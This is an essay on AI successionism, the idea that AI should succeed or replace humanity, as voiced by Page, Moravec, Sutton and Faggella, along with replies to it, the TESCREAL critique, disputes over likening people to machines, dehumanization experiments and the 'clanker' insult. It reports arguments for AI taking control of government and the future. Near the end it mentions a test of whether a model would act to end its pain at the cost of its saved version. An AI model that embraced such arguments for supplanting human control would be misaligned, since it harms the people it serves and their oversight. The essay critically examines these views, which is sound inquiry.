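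In July 2015, Elon Musk and Larry Page argued about digital life at Musk's birthday party in Napa Valley, California. Page was then chief executive of Google and had been Musk's friend for more than a decade. Another guest was the physicist Max Tegmark, who had co-founded the Future of Life Institute to promote research on AI safety. Tegmark (2017) recounts in *Life 3.0* that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Page thought the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free rather than trying to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist", meaning that he treated some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon.

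New York Times reporters later spoke to two people who had been at the party. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Page expected humans to eventually merge with machines, and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best one won. Musk answered that if that happened, the machines would destroy humanity. Many onlookers seemed astonished but amused, and took the exchange for another esoteric Silicon Valley argument.

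Musk told a harsher version in April 2026, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI, which he had co-founded after the quarrel. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* reports that he said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and Page had replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived. Roytburg's (2026) *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* adds that Musk told the jury OpenAI existed because of that one insult.

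The public knows about the quarrel mainly from Musk and Tegmark, whose accounts don't include Page's side. Musk also had a reason to tell the story as he did. He was accusing OpenAI of betraying a mission to benefit humanity, and the insult cast him as humanity's defender. Tegmark describes Page as sure that things would turn out well, which is different from not caring whether everyone dies.

The accounts disagree about other details. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the argument at a birthday party in 2013, according to Fox Business' *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Musk called the insult "specieist" "the last straw", and Metz and colleagues write that the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. But Musk testified that Page cut him off for recruiting the researcher Ilya Sutskever to OpenAI. Musk was also angry that Google had bought DeepMind, an AI company in which he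 had invested. The insult may therefore have contributed less to the end of the friendship than Musk suggests.

Tegmark also disagreed with Page, but he calls him thoughtful and his defense of digital life eloquent. Musk called the same position insane. Perhaps Tegmark found it easier to be charitable because, unlike Musk, he hadn't been accused of anything.

### From Moravec to the "worthy successor"

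Page was repeating an idea that the roboticist Hans Moravec had popularized in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. In a 1989 article, quoted in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, Moravec cheerfully predicted that humanity would last no more than about a hundred years and suggested ways to speed its end. But he imagined a future that could be quite comfortable for humans. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) wrote that humanity might produce "a worthy successor" and then live on a pension. Robots would do all the work, governments would tax the robot companies, and the retirement age would fall until nearly everyone received a pension from birth.

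Only humans would ever have the vote in this scheme. Moravec expected "few qualms" about keeping even superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", because engineers could build them to enjoy it. Page would presumably have called this specieist. Anyone who wanted to become a machine would have to give up their legal status as a human and leave Earth. Moravec expected the quick to eat the slow in space, where human laws would have little force.

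Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, offers humans no such guarantees. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession is inevitable. He argued that nobody governs humanity as a whole and can impose a single plan, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

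Sutton counts augmented humans among the possible successors, and he thinks people can choose whether to regard AIs as strangers or as offspring. So far, living things have copied themselves without understanding how they work, and he regards the arrival of minds designed by other minds as one of the great stages of the universe. In *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk, he urges people to embrace this step "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

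The first step of his argument for inevitability has a gap, because countries have restricted some weapons without sharing a view of how to run the world. Even if succession were certain, that wouldn't make it good, just as the certainty of death doesn't make death good. Patel accepted all four steps and still wanted to influence what the successors would be like. He said that a Russian in the 1900s who was fed up with the tsar should have asked what kind of change was on offer before supporting it. He also wasn't reassured by the idea that AIs might count as part of the human family, since Nazis were human too.

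Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, has built a small movement around Moravec's phrase. He defines a worthy successor as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would "gladly prefer that it (not humanity) control the government", as Torres quotes him. He has held invitation-only symposiums in San Francisco and New York. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by Sigal Samuel, describes the New York symposium, where Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now. Brad Carson, a former congressman, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool. Faggella called him brave, since most people in the room disagreed.

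Musk once distinguished between "the extinctionists and the humanists" and counted himself among the humanists. In court in April 2026, he still presented himself as the man Page had insulted for caring about people. Less than six months later, he described the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a success for a "biological bootloader", much as Page could have done by the swimming pool in 2015.

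### The argument, premise by premise

Successionists differ about the details, but a fair version of their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A life matters because of the mind that lives it, including what that mind can feel, understand and create. Its species and the material it is made of don't matter in themselves.
2. Artificial minds could have these valuable qualities.
3. They could have far more of them than humans do. They might have richer experiences, exist in much greater numbers and live in places where humans can't.
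4. Humans and these minds will eventually compete for something limited, such as energy or control over the future.
5. Anyone who would still put humans first needs a reason, and "they are my species" is no better a reason than "they are my race".

The conclusion is that humans should make way, or at least shouldn't resist.

Much of the argument for replacing humanity is hard to dismiss. Most people would think it wrong to torture a friendly, intelligent alien, so they already accept that moral concern can extend beyond humans. Guillaume Verdon, who founded effective accelerationism, regards loyalty to humanity as an extension of loyalty to family, tribe and nation. He told an interviewer that people have a genetic tendency to favor such groups and that he saw no reason for humans to be "the final form of living beings".

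The argument depends on the fourth premise more than successionists usually admit. Without it, the argument supports creating wonderful artificial minds and letting humans live alongside them. The philosopher Derek Shiller, whom Torres quotes, makes the competition explicit by arguing that the resources that keep humans alive could support artificial creatures with better lives, and that humanity should therefore engineer its own extinction. But most of space is useless to humans, and Earth is a tiny share of what a successor could use.

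### Replies to the argument

The blogger Scott Alexander takes successionism seriously and asks what the successors would be like. In *Should The Future Be Human?* he imagines robots and cyborgs who settle the galaxy, make art that humans couldn't follow and remember their ancestors fondly. He also imagines an unconscious machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which kills everyone and fills the galaxy with them. He could side with Page in the first case and with Musk in the second. Nobody knows whether every sufficiently intelligent machine would be conscious, whether a society of AIs would contain separate individuals, or whether AIs would care about music. According to Tegmark, Page said over dinner that the question of consciousness was a red herring, which is hard to defend if value lies in minds.

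Alexander also doubts that humans will avoid replacement by merging with AI. For about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, teams of humans and computers could beat computers playing alone. Then adding a human no longer helped. He expects human-AI hybrids to be useful for a similarly short time.

Alexander also considers successors that are conscious, curious and everything else one could ask for. He imagines scientists detecting a fleet of them coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. He thinks even Page would want to fight them, and that nobody would call this bigotry, just as nobody would call a Native American racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe out his people. Beings with a right to life may defend it, even against superior beings. Alexander would find replacement easiest to accept if the AIs didn't want to impose it by force.

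This objection seems to deserve more attention from successionists than it gets, because it defeats the argument for replacing humanity even if we accept that species doesn't matter. A billionaire with a richer inner life than his neighbor isn't entitled to the neighbor's house. The objection doesn't apply if people die out gradually and willingly, but a future in which everyone freely agrees to that is very different from the one Shiller describes.

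Samuel rejects the cosmic point of view itself. In her opinion, value is always value *to* someone, and human beings are valuable to themselves. People have been changing themselves at least since farming altered their jaws, so she doesn't want to keep the species exactly as it is, and she thinks humanists need a better account of which changes to welcome. A successionist could reply that AIs would be valuable to themselves as well, and that members of any privileged group could use her reasoning to put themselves first. Her view explains why humans needn't apologize for wanting to survive, but not how they should treat others who also want to survive.

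On LessWrong, a forum where people have argued about AI risk for many years, some critics of successionism attack its attempts to define what is valuable. Successionists sometimes say that the universe should contain as much complexity or intelligence as possible. By some mathematical definitions, though, random noise is maximally complex, and nobody wants a universe of noise. Opponents compare the successionist to someone who offers to replace a forest with plastic plants that are greener and more varied. Defenders answer that plastic plants wouldn't make a better forest, but that someone with enough skill could grow one that nearly everyone would prefer to the original. Some of them feel no closer to humans who will live 10,000 years from now than to AIs of the same period. By then the two sides disagree about what they care about, and arguments may not settle that.

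In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit tries to explain why successionism appeals to people. He suggests that people who work on AI, or have friends who do, feel a painful tension between that work and its dangers, and look for a story in which they are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good. Successionism is one such story, and so is "it's better if the good guys develop AGI", which is popular among people who worry about AI. Kulveit may well be right about the psychology, but people can believe true things for bad reasons, so his account gives no reason to think the successionists are wrong.

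Taken together, the replies leave successionists with a good case against cruelty to AIs and a much weaker one for replacing anybody.

### Is it dehumanizing?

Some successionist rhetoric likens people to objects. Musk compares them to a bootloader, which is a piece of software, and Faggella compares them to a torch that one runner hands to the next. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, quotes Faggella's prediction that moral value won't belong forever to "opposable thumbs", a phrase that reduces people to a body part they share with apes.

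The underlying belief doesn't require a low view of humans. A successionist can think that humans are rational, warm and precious, and that something better is possible. Asked to rate people on the ape-to-human picture, he might give every group the top score of 100 and still think a being could rank above it.

Research on hatred and war may reveal little about successionists, who argue that AI should replace humanity, since they have no enemy to punish or rival group to fear. Rai and colleagues' work on people who accept harm as a means to an end seems more relevant, but the people in their studies approved more of such harm when they saw the victim as less able to think and feel. Successionists can argue for sacrificing people without dehumanizing them, by granting that humans have rich minds but giving more weight to the richer minds they expect AIs to have.

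Including oneself in the ranking makes the remark less contemptuous, but it doesn't make anyone safer. If somebody proposed replacing Canada's population with superior machines, Canadians would feel threatened, and they would have no reason to feel safer if the proposal covered every other country too.

Listeners can hear a remark about cosmic evolution as a message that they are expendable, depending partly on whether they get a choice. Sutton told Patel that people should seek change that is "voluntary rather than imposed", and a listener who hears only that may think him eccentric and harmless. But when asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA, according to a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Landymore, reporting on the same essay, quotes him as adding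 that if humans really were holding the universe back, "I think it would be OK".

It also matters whether the speaker expects to share everyone else's fate. At the New York symposium, a biologist told Samuel that AI should direct its own merger with humanity and that only a select group of people would make it through. She suspected he meant the sort of people who attend such symposiums. This version of successionism ranks some humans above others instead of taking a humble view of all humans, so the studies of ordinary dehumanization seem relevant again.

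Listeners will probably also ask how soon the speaker expects this to happen and whether he can bring it about. A philosopher who thinks something else will replace humans in a million years threatens nobody. But another of Samuel's drinking companions was a researcher helping to build AIs at a major company. He said cheerfully that he was okay with humans not surviving, since these AIs had learned from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

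The last sign is contempt for people who object. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told the Wall Street Journal that some AI researchers think the public can't be trusted on this subject because a "reprehensible mind virus" makes people favor humans. The wording is Lanier's, and he dislikes the attitude, so the researchers might put it more politely. If they do talk this way, they are using the language of disease about other humans but not about themselves.

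### What the public thinks

Samuel guesses that the average person would find the symposium's views repugnant. She is probably right, but the polls that critics cite don't measure opinion of those views. Truthdig mentions a 2023 survey in which 55 percent of Americans were very or somewhat worried that AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. People can worry about extinction without having considered whether a conscious successor would make it less bad, and someone who thought so might still answer "very worried".

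No experiment seems to have compared how people rate a speaker's honesty, competence and goodwill after hearing either a successionist argument or a different view of AI. Such a study could also vary details that seem likely to matter, such as whether the speaker insists on consent. Nor does anyone appear to have measured whether ordinary people who hear the bootloader and torch metaphors conclude that AI developers see them as less than fully human (meta-dehumanization). Stories about Musk, Tegmark and the guests at a few parties are a poor substitute for such studies, because nearly all of these people were wealthy, technically minded or already interested in the subject.

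### Why critics group safety advocates with successionists

The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru think the quarrel between Musk and Page was a family quarrel. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements:

- *Transhumanism*, the wish to transform human beings with technology
- *Extropianism*, an optimistic, libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s
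- *Singularitarianism*, the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform the world, and the effort to make this go well
- *Cosmism*, the hope that intelligence will spread through the universe and reshape it
- *Rationalism*, here meaning the community that grew up around LessWrong and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky
- *Effective altruism*, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good
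- *Longtermism*, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority

Many AI safety advocates came from rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, the last three ideologies in what Torres and Gebru call the TESCREAL bundle. Torres and Gebru argue that the whole bundle descends from twentieth-century eugenics and helped start the race to build artificial general intelligence, a machine that could do any mental task a human can.

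There is decent evidence of social ties. According to Metz and colleagues, Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis to Peter Thiel, who became the company's first major investor. Google later bought DeepMind for $650 million. In January 2015, Tegmark's institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that helped make AI safety a respectable subject. Yudkowsky, Musk, Hassabis and the philosopher Nick Bostrom attended. Sutton also attended and gave what Tegmark calls a passionate defense of the opposite view.

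Some of the ideas also overlap. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for protecting humanity from extinction. But in a passage Truthdig quotes, he also writes that keeping humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy", and that people may need to become something beyond present-day humans. Torres objects that longtermists use "humanity" to include posthuman descendants. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could disappear without "human extinction", as long as suitable successors remained. Torres calls the disappearance of the species *terminal extinction* and its disappearance without successors *final extinction*, and claims that these thinkers care only about the second.

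Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if this were the only way, and a reliable way, to get "god-like" superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun. This is startling from a leading safety advocate, but he would accept the sacrifice only under those conditions. He has argued for years that nobody knows how to build such beings, that an attempt would kill everyone for nothing, and that governments should stop it. Torres's case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is weaker still. Altman signed up to have his brain preserved so that somebody could upload it to a computer, but this hope for himself is little evidence of what he wants for everyone else.

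Safety advocates reply that they oppose replacement, and that sharing roots with its supporters doesn't mean sharing their goals. Tegmark puts Page among the "digital utopians" and his own allies in a separate "beneficial-AI movement", because the utopians see no need to worry. Much of the most detailed criticism of successionism has come from writers close to the safety movement, including Alexander and Kulveit. Several effective accelerationists also reject the successionist label. The investor Garry Tan has written that effective accelerationism is not about replacing humans with robots, but Verdon has agreed that the consciousness he wants to preserve needn't be human.

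The advocates' reply is right about the present and less convincing about the distant future. Hardly any of them want an AI to take over in the next few decades, and many have devoted their careers to preventing it. But Alexander says he might accept a successor that was conscious, peaceful and worthy of trust, and he is unlikely to be the only one. Torres illustrates the disagreement well with the case of Musk, arguing that he was never worried that something would replace humanity, only about *what* would replace it. Musk's post of October 2026 makes that reading look more plausible than it did when Torres proposed it.

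Torres has a weaker case for calling the broad definition of "humanity" a trick, because Ord published his hopes for posthumans in a book that anyone can buy. But most people who see a campaign against human extinction won't have read it, and will assume that the campaigners mean people like themselves. If they later learn that a prominent campaigner would accept a world without *Homo sapiens*, they may feel deceived, even if nobody lied.

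That could harm safety advocates more than being seen as gloomy or odd. Listeners who think the advocates exaggerate can check their evidence, but those who decide that they secretly favor replacement will doubt their goodwill and may take each denial as further proof of concealment. The suspicion would also fall on people who have never thought about posthumans. More than 8,000 people signed the open letter that came out of the Puerto Rico conference, and most of them probably had no position on terminal extinction.

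Nobody seems to have measured how many people have heard of TESCREAL, or whether it has made them trust safety advocates less. The writer Jasmine Sun argues, in an interview summarized by Zershaaneh Qureshi, that it is hard to advance safety policy when prominent figures can't even agree that humans should stay in control. An advocate who believes they should can say so plainly, specify that "humans" means the people alive now and their children, and disclose any exceptions before a critic finds them.

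## Comparing people to machines: "stochastic parrots" and the energy used to "train a human"

Successionists rank future AIs above people. In the AI debate, it is much more common to liken people to machines, by describing a person as a kind of computer or as something that takes years to train. A scientist can make these comparisons as part of a serious theory of the mind, but someone described this way may still hear a claim that they have no inner life.

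### The parrot and the retort

In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published a paper on the risks of ever larger language models, including their energy use and their potential to mislead readers. They called the models "stochastic parrots" (stochastic means governed by probability). In the definition Bender later quoted, such a system "haphazardly" stitches words together according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning".

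This is a claim about machines, and Bender had argued for it a year earlier with the linguist Alexander Koller. They reasoned that language pairs forms with meanings, and that a model that learns only from text has access only to the forms. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and learns to imitate their messages, but has never seen anything they write about. The word "haphazardly" is hard to reconcile with what language models can do now. But good performance doesn't settle the argument, because Bender and Koller were asking whether the words mean anything to the system.

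Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Twitter in December 2022, days after his company released ChatGPT: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". If he meant that people also speak partly by predicting likely words, he may be right. In that case, predicting words is compatible with understanding them, and the label is less damning for machines than Bender thinks. If he meant that people's words also lack meaning, the claim would make his own post meaningless.

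The retort was probably a joke about the phrase more than about people. Bender takes such retorts seriously anyway because of how she defines dehumanization. Her definition covers failing to perceive someone as fully human, being perceived that way, and any act that expresses this failure or *entails* that someone isn't fully human. She counts having an inner life and a point of view as part of being fully human. A stochastic parrot has neither, so calling a person one entails that she isn't fully human. By Bender's definition, that is dehumanizing even if the speaker does it unintentionally and only means to be clever.

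Bender's complaint about calling the brain a computer draws on Baria and Cross, who think the comparison encourages people to rank reason above emotion, a habit that has helped to justify ranking men above women and one race above another. In a February 2026 lecture, Bender quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who warned in 1985 that people who talk about machines in human terms tend to start talking about humans in mechanical ones.

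Bender has a more specific objection to Blaise Agüera y Arcas's comparison of language models with Deafblind people. He was arguing against what he called "modality chauvinism", the assumption that concepts depend on one particular sense, and cited Helen Keller, who was Deafblind, and Daniel Kish, who is blind. Bender answers that he can't show that language models have inner lives or relationships, so in her view he only likens disabled people to something plainly not human.

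In Agüera y Arcas's defense, using Keller as a counterexample to a claim about the senses doesn't diminish her, since his argument only works if she had a full set of concepts. However, she is not a very good counterexample. She had touch, and a teacher who spelled words into her hand while she felt the things they named, which is much more than a model trained on text gets.

Bender also has a point about who gets picked for these comparisons, since people don't defend language models by likening them to sighted professors. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), based on interviews with people who build human-like AI, similarly reports that interviewees often associated robots with habits many autistic people prefer, such as communicating by text. The interviewees may have meant no insult, but people whose humanity has been questioned have more reason to mind such comparisons.

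### Explaining a capacity or assigning a value

Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have held since the 1960s that thinking is a form of computation. They mean this as a hypothesis about how people remember, perceive and reason. It may be false, but it need not lower anyone's worth. Doctors describe the heart as a pump without thinking less of their patients. If grief and friendship turn out to depend on computation, they will matter as much as they did before. Mechanistic dehumanization means denying that people have warmth, feeling or a will of their own, traits that a computational theory is meant to explain.

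Bender partly allows for this. Her lecture slides describe "the brain is a computer" as a scientific metaphor that neuroscientists use and debate, and "the computer is a brain" as a public relations metaphor. She still thinks the two metaphors together do harm. The hypothesis also doesn't support Altman's retort, since a brain could be a computer without computing anything like what a language model computes.

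The dispute depends on whether a speaker is explaining a capacity or assigning a value, and the best clue is what the speaker concludes from the comparison. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likened the training of AI models to human evolution and everyday learning. He was comparing ways of learning, and though the comparison could be wrong, it doesn't seem to demean anyone. A manager who says that warehouse workers are machines, and concludes that they don't need breaks, is assigning a value. Altman's best-known comparison falls between the two, because he was talking about how much energy it takes to train a person or an AI model.

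### What Altman said in New Delhi

On 20 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit, Altman gave an onstage interview to Anant Goenka of The Indian Express Group. Altman first called the claim that each ChatGPT query uses gallons of water "totally insane". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026), Goenka then mentioned claims that one query uses as much energy as several smartphone charges.

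Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*, reports that Altman called concern about AI's energy needs "fair" and said the world should move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power. But he thought it unfair to compare the energy used to train a model with the energy a person uses to answer one question. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said, and some of the audience laughed. He said it takes about 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time, as well as the evolution of the hundred billion people who had ever lived, who learned to escape predators and do science. He thought the fair comparison was between the energy a trained model uses to answer a question and the energy a person uses, and said that AI had "probably" caught up on that basis.

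His point about accounting is sound. If training takes energy *T*, and the trained model then gives *N* answers that take energy *e* each, then

$$\text{average energy per answer} = \frac{T}{N} + e$$

One can compare a model with a person on the whole sum or on *e* alone, but comparing the model's *T* with the person's *e* makes no sense.

Anyone can roughly check his conclusion about *e*. In a June 2025 essay that Willison (2025) quotes, Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses that much energy in about a minute. By this estimate, ChatGPT uses less energy than a brain on questions that would take a person more than a minute, and more on quicker ones. But the ChatGPT figure is Altman's own, and Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that it predates GPT-5 and that consumption varies with the task.

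The argument about 20 years of food is worse. People eat whether or not anyone asks them questions, so using ChatGPT doesn't save the food, while a new data center adds to the demand for power. Evolution belongs on both sides of the comparison, because language models learn from what humans have written. And the energy used in a childhood counts as training energy only if the purpose of childhood is to produce answers. Altman probably didn't believe that. He needed a human equivalent of *T*, and childhood was the obvious candidate. But this step makes his accounting start to look like a judgment of what people are worth.

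### How the remark spread

The next day, an X account called Chief Nerd posted a clip of the answer. Tom's Hardware's *AI energy efficiency comparisons unfair, bleats Sam Altman* (2026) reproduces the text of the post. An ellipsis replaces Altman's mention of the energy a person needs for one answer, and the text ends at the 20 years of food, before the comparison he thought fair. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East and Gizmodo's *Sam Altman* also left out that comparison.

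Landymore's *Sam Altman Fumes That It Takes Longer to Train a Human* keeps the words about a single human answer but rearranges the argument. Landymore quotes the passage on food and evolution, then writes that "measured that way" Altman thought AI had probably caught up. Altman had said this about answers from a model that was already trained. The headline also refers to "all that wasteful food" humans eat, though Altman never called the food wasteful. Five months later, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by Sam Altman* (2026) still presented the sentence as a defense of the energy used to train AI.

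Shortening the answer made it look as if Altman had complained that humans use too much energy. Matteo Wong quoted nearly all of it in his Atlantic article *Sam Altman Is Losing His Grip on Humanity* (2026) and still objected to the comparison, which he took as a sign that Altman "views people and machines on equal terms". Wong argues that if AI executives believe this, they might find it easy to treat humans as collateral damage, and that even if they are only marketing their products, the message is misanthropic. He puts Amodei's analogy in the same category, which seems unfair to Amodei. Wong also objected that the main worry about AI's energy use is the carbon it adds to the atmosphere, and that the energy used to raise children has no bearing on that.

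Others reacted similarly. People on social media called the remark "dystopian" and "antihuman", Gizmodo reports. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the Indian software company Zoho, wrote that he didn't want to see technology equated with human beings. The left-wing technology critic Paris Marx went further in Disconnect's *Sam Altman’s anti-human worldview*, writing that Altman had "downgraded" human life to the level of a machine. Marx also saw a suggestion that humanity itself might need managing if resources ran short. Altman didn't suggest this, but counting people and machines in the same energy budget invites the question of which to cut.

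Conservatives make a similar complaint. The American Spectator's *The Digital Crucifixion of Christianity* warns that AI systems without Christian foundations will treat people as "nothing more than biological machines" and deny the soul. Both the article and Marx hold that human life has worth regardless of what it produces, though the article isn't about Altman's remark and Marx makes no appeal to the soul.

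No controlled study appears to have measured how people reacted to the remark. The articles and posts come from people who chose to respond, and some had made up their minds about Altman long before. Marx opens one article by wishing to see him in prison for life, so the remark can't have reduced Marx's trust in him much. Researchers could show some people the whole answer, others the shortened one, and others the same point about energy without the words "train a human", and then ask them all whether Altman seems competent, honest and well-disposed. That would show how much the editing and the comparison each reduced trust in him.

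### Does human-like AI make people seem less human?

The closest experiments concern machines that resemble people. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) proposed that when a machine seems to have feelings, people begin to put it in the same category as humans, and then rate the machine as more human and people as less so. They call this assimilation, and they preregistered their main studies.

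In the first study, 195 people watched a video of the same humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind. They were also somewhat more willing to support treating workers badly, such as by replacing their meals with shakes or housing them in tiny capsule rooms (3.04 versus 2.64 on a seven-point scale, *d* = 0.38). Their general attitude toward humans was no more negative, so dislike of people doesn't seem to explain the result.

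In the second study, 451 people were asked directly how human other people seem, with statements such as that they are "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Viewers of the dancing robot again dehumanized people more (3.32 against 2.99). But when participants also read that the robot had X-ray and thermal vision, the result reversed, and viewers of the dancing robot dehumanized people less (2.83 against 3.16). Kim and McGill had predicted this because they thought an obviously superhuman machine would remind people of the boundary between humans and machines. The reversal counts against the simpler explanation that impressive machines make humans look incompetent.

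The third study separated feeling from intelligence. Its 651 participants read about an AI therapist that responds to emotions, an AI that makes medical diagnoses, or a plain program that summarizes surveys. Dehumanization averaged 3.12 after the therapist, 2.92 after the diagnostic AI and 2.86 after the survey program. Only the therapist differed significantly from the survey program, and the clear increase was in the mechanistic kind of dehumanization. (The *p*-value given for that comparison should be about .006, not .002, which doesn't affect the conclusion.)

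The fourth study used a choice with real consequences. Participants read an article that described AI as either emotionally gifted or emotionally limited. They then placed a typical person on a scale from 0, a mindless object, to 100, a fully developed human. The average was 77.8 among those who read about gifted AI and 83.4 among the others. Next, participants read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and chose whether they would like an Amazon or a Costco gift card if they won a draw. About 65 percent of the gifted-AI group chose Amazon, compared with 52 percent of the other group.

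The fourth study has a problem like the one in Bandura's shock experiment. The article about limited AI praised human empathy and intuition, so it may have raised people's standing, and the article about the wonders of AI may have done nothing to lower it. The second article may also have made a technology company's gift card more appealing. The third study is more convincing on the first point because it had a fairly neutral control group.

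The *Methodological Details Appendix* describes a further experiment, in which 844 people could promise part of a possible prize to charity. When the shopping assistant they saw was an AI, people offered less if it had a human-like mascot and conversation (1,318 of 5,000 points) than if it was plainer (1,716). A talking mascot for an ordinary website made no significant difference.

All these effects are small to moderate, and Kim and McGill measured them within minutes, among people taking online surveys. Several results are barely statistically significant, so replications by other researchers would help. On average, participants still saw a wide gap between people and machines. Even those who had read about emotionally gifted AI rated AI agents only 41 out of 100 on average, though individual ratings varied a lot.

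If the theory is right, Bender's insistence on how little language models resemble people should help protect people's standing. LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse* (2025) similarly advises companies to emphasize how AI differs from humans. *I Hadn't Thought About That* recommends giving AI agents neurodiverse habits so that people come to see those habits as normal. This is riskier because, although it might work, it might instead lead people to associate autistic people more closely with machines.

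Kim and McGill varied how AI was presented and did not test remarks that liken people to machines. Altman was comparing how much energy people and AIs need to answer questions, which has more to do with intelligence than with feeling. The intelligent but unfeeling AI in the third study had no detectable effect. These experiments give little reason to think that his remark made listeners see other people as less human, though it may have convinced many of them that Altman sees people that way.

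## "Clanker" and the effects of how people talk about AI systems

Altman's critics thought he had lowered people to the level of machines. "Clanker," an insult for the machines themselves, had become popular the summer before.

### From Star Wars to customer service

Axios' *Clankers* traces the word to *Republic Commando*, a 2005 Star Wars video game. Characters in the series *The Clone Wars* also used it, and fans of the games kept using it as an in-joke on Reddit. According to Michigan Public, Aleksic told NPR that people were already asking for "a slur for AI" in January 2025. He thinks "clanker" met that demand because it sounds like what it describes, whereas older science-fiction insults such as "skin-job" made less sense. By August people were also applying it to chatbots.

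People often use "clanker" to joke about bad service. One post on X, "When u call customer service and a clanker picks up", got more than 200,000 likes. The caller's real complaint is presumably with the company that won't let him speak to a person. Senator Gallego's bill on call centers, which he introduced with the Republican Jim Justice, addresses the same complaint.

According to journalists, other people use the word to protest against machines taking jobs. *Enregisterment and AI-Conditioned Pejoratives* (Mütt, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Tartu in Estonia, examined 20 media articles about "clanker" and similar words, and 13 of them mentioned economic displacement or fear for jobs. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of people who say "clanker" why they say it.

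A third group of jokes re-enacts racism with robots as the victims. In a TikTok video with more than 7.7 million views, a young Black man plays a father in 2044 whose daughter has brought home a robot boyfriend. He asks about the robot's intentions while coughing "clanker" into his fist. The joke only works if viewers recognize the bigoted father from real life. Some will think it mocks him, while others think the format lets people enjoy the bigotry. Salon's *Is “clanker” a slur?* quotes a user who called the meme an excuse for white people to "almost say slurs with plausible deniability". Variants such as "wireback" and "tinskin" copy slurs for Mexican immigrants and Native Americans, which makes that suspicion hard to dismiss.

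Other insults target people who use AI. "Bot licker" adapts "bootlicker", and "prompstitute" refers to people who generate their work by prompting a model. "Cogsucker" started as a word for AI itself but now mostly refers to people who have relationships with chatbots, and some Reddit users object that it is homophobic. The people these words insult can read them. The words are crude and contemptuous, but they don't liken anyone to an animal or a machine, so they express dislike more than they dehumanize.

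### Arguing over whether it is a slur

The linguist Geoffrey Nunberg, whom Axios quotes, reserved "slur" for words that disparage people for properties such as race, religion or gender. Sailors call motorboat owners "stinkpotters", but hardly anyone would call that a slur. "Clanker" isn't a slur by this standard either. Yet in 13 of the articles that Mütt examined, the headline used "slur" without a hedge, though the article itself was more tentative.

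Mütt also collected 177 items from 22 Reddit communities, and 118 of the items contained explicit argument about the words. He chose the material because people were arguing in it, so it shows which arguments people find worth making but not how common any opinion is.

Many users accept that "clanker" isn't a slur but still want people to stop using it. Some think it was harmless among Star Wars fans and became harmful when people with other motives adopted it. Others want to leave the judgment to Black users, who know the history the jokes draw on. A few ask for "non-racist" slurs for AI, but these may be hard to find, because much of the force of a made-up slur comes from its resemblance to a real one.

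Their opponents answer that taking the word so seriously insults people targeted by real slurs. They see "clanker" as resistance to large corporations, and think a community with a shared grievance shouldn't police its members over something silly. Other users are tired of the debate. One finds the word so lame that he wonders whether AI companies planted it to make their critics look out of touch.

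### Can a machine be dehumanized?

Strictly speaking, an AI can't be dehumanized, but people who ask about this usually want to know if contempt for an AI could be wrong in the way that contempt for a person is.

The simplest reply to concerns about abusing AI systems is that nothing gets hurt. In October 2026, a website called Research Chamber claimed to put three language models through a kind of torture chamber to test, for example, whether a model in pain would press a button that ended the pain but deleted its last saved version. Hawking (2026), in *'Torturing' LLMs Is Not Real*, argued that the site only gets the models to write bad torture fiction, because pain requires consciousness and he thinks they don't have it. Reddit users often make the same point when they deny that "clanker" is a slur.

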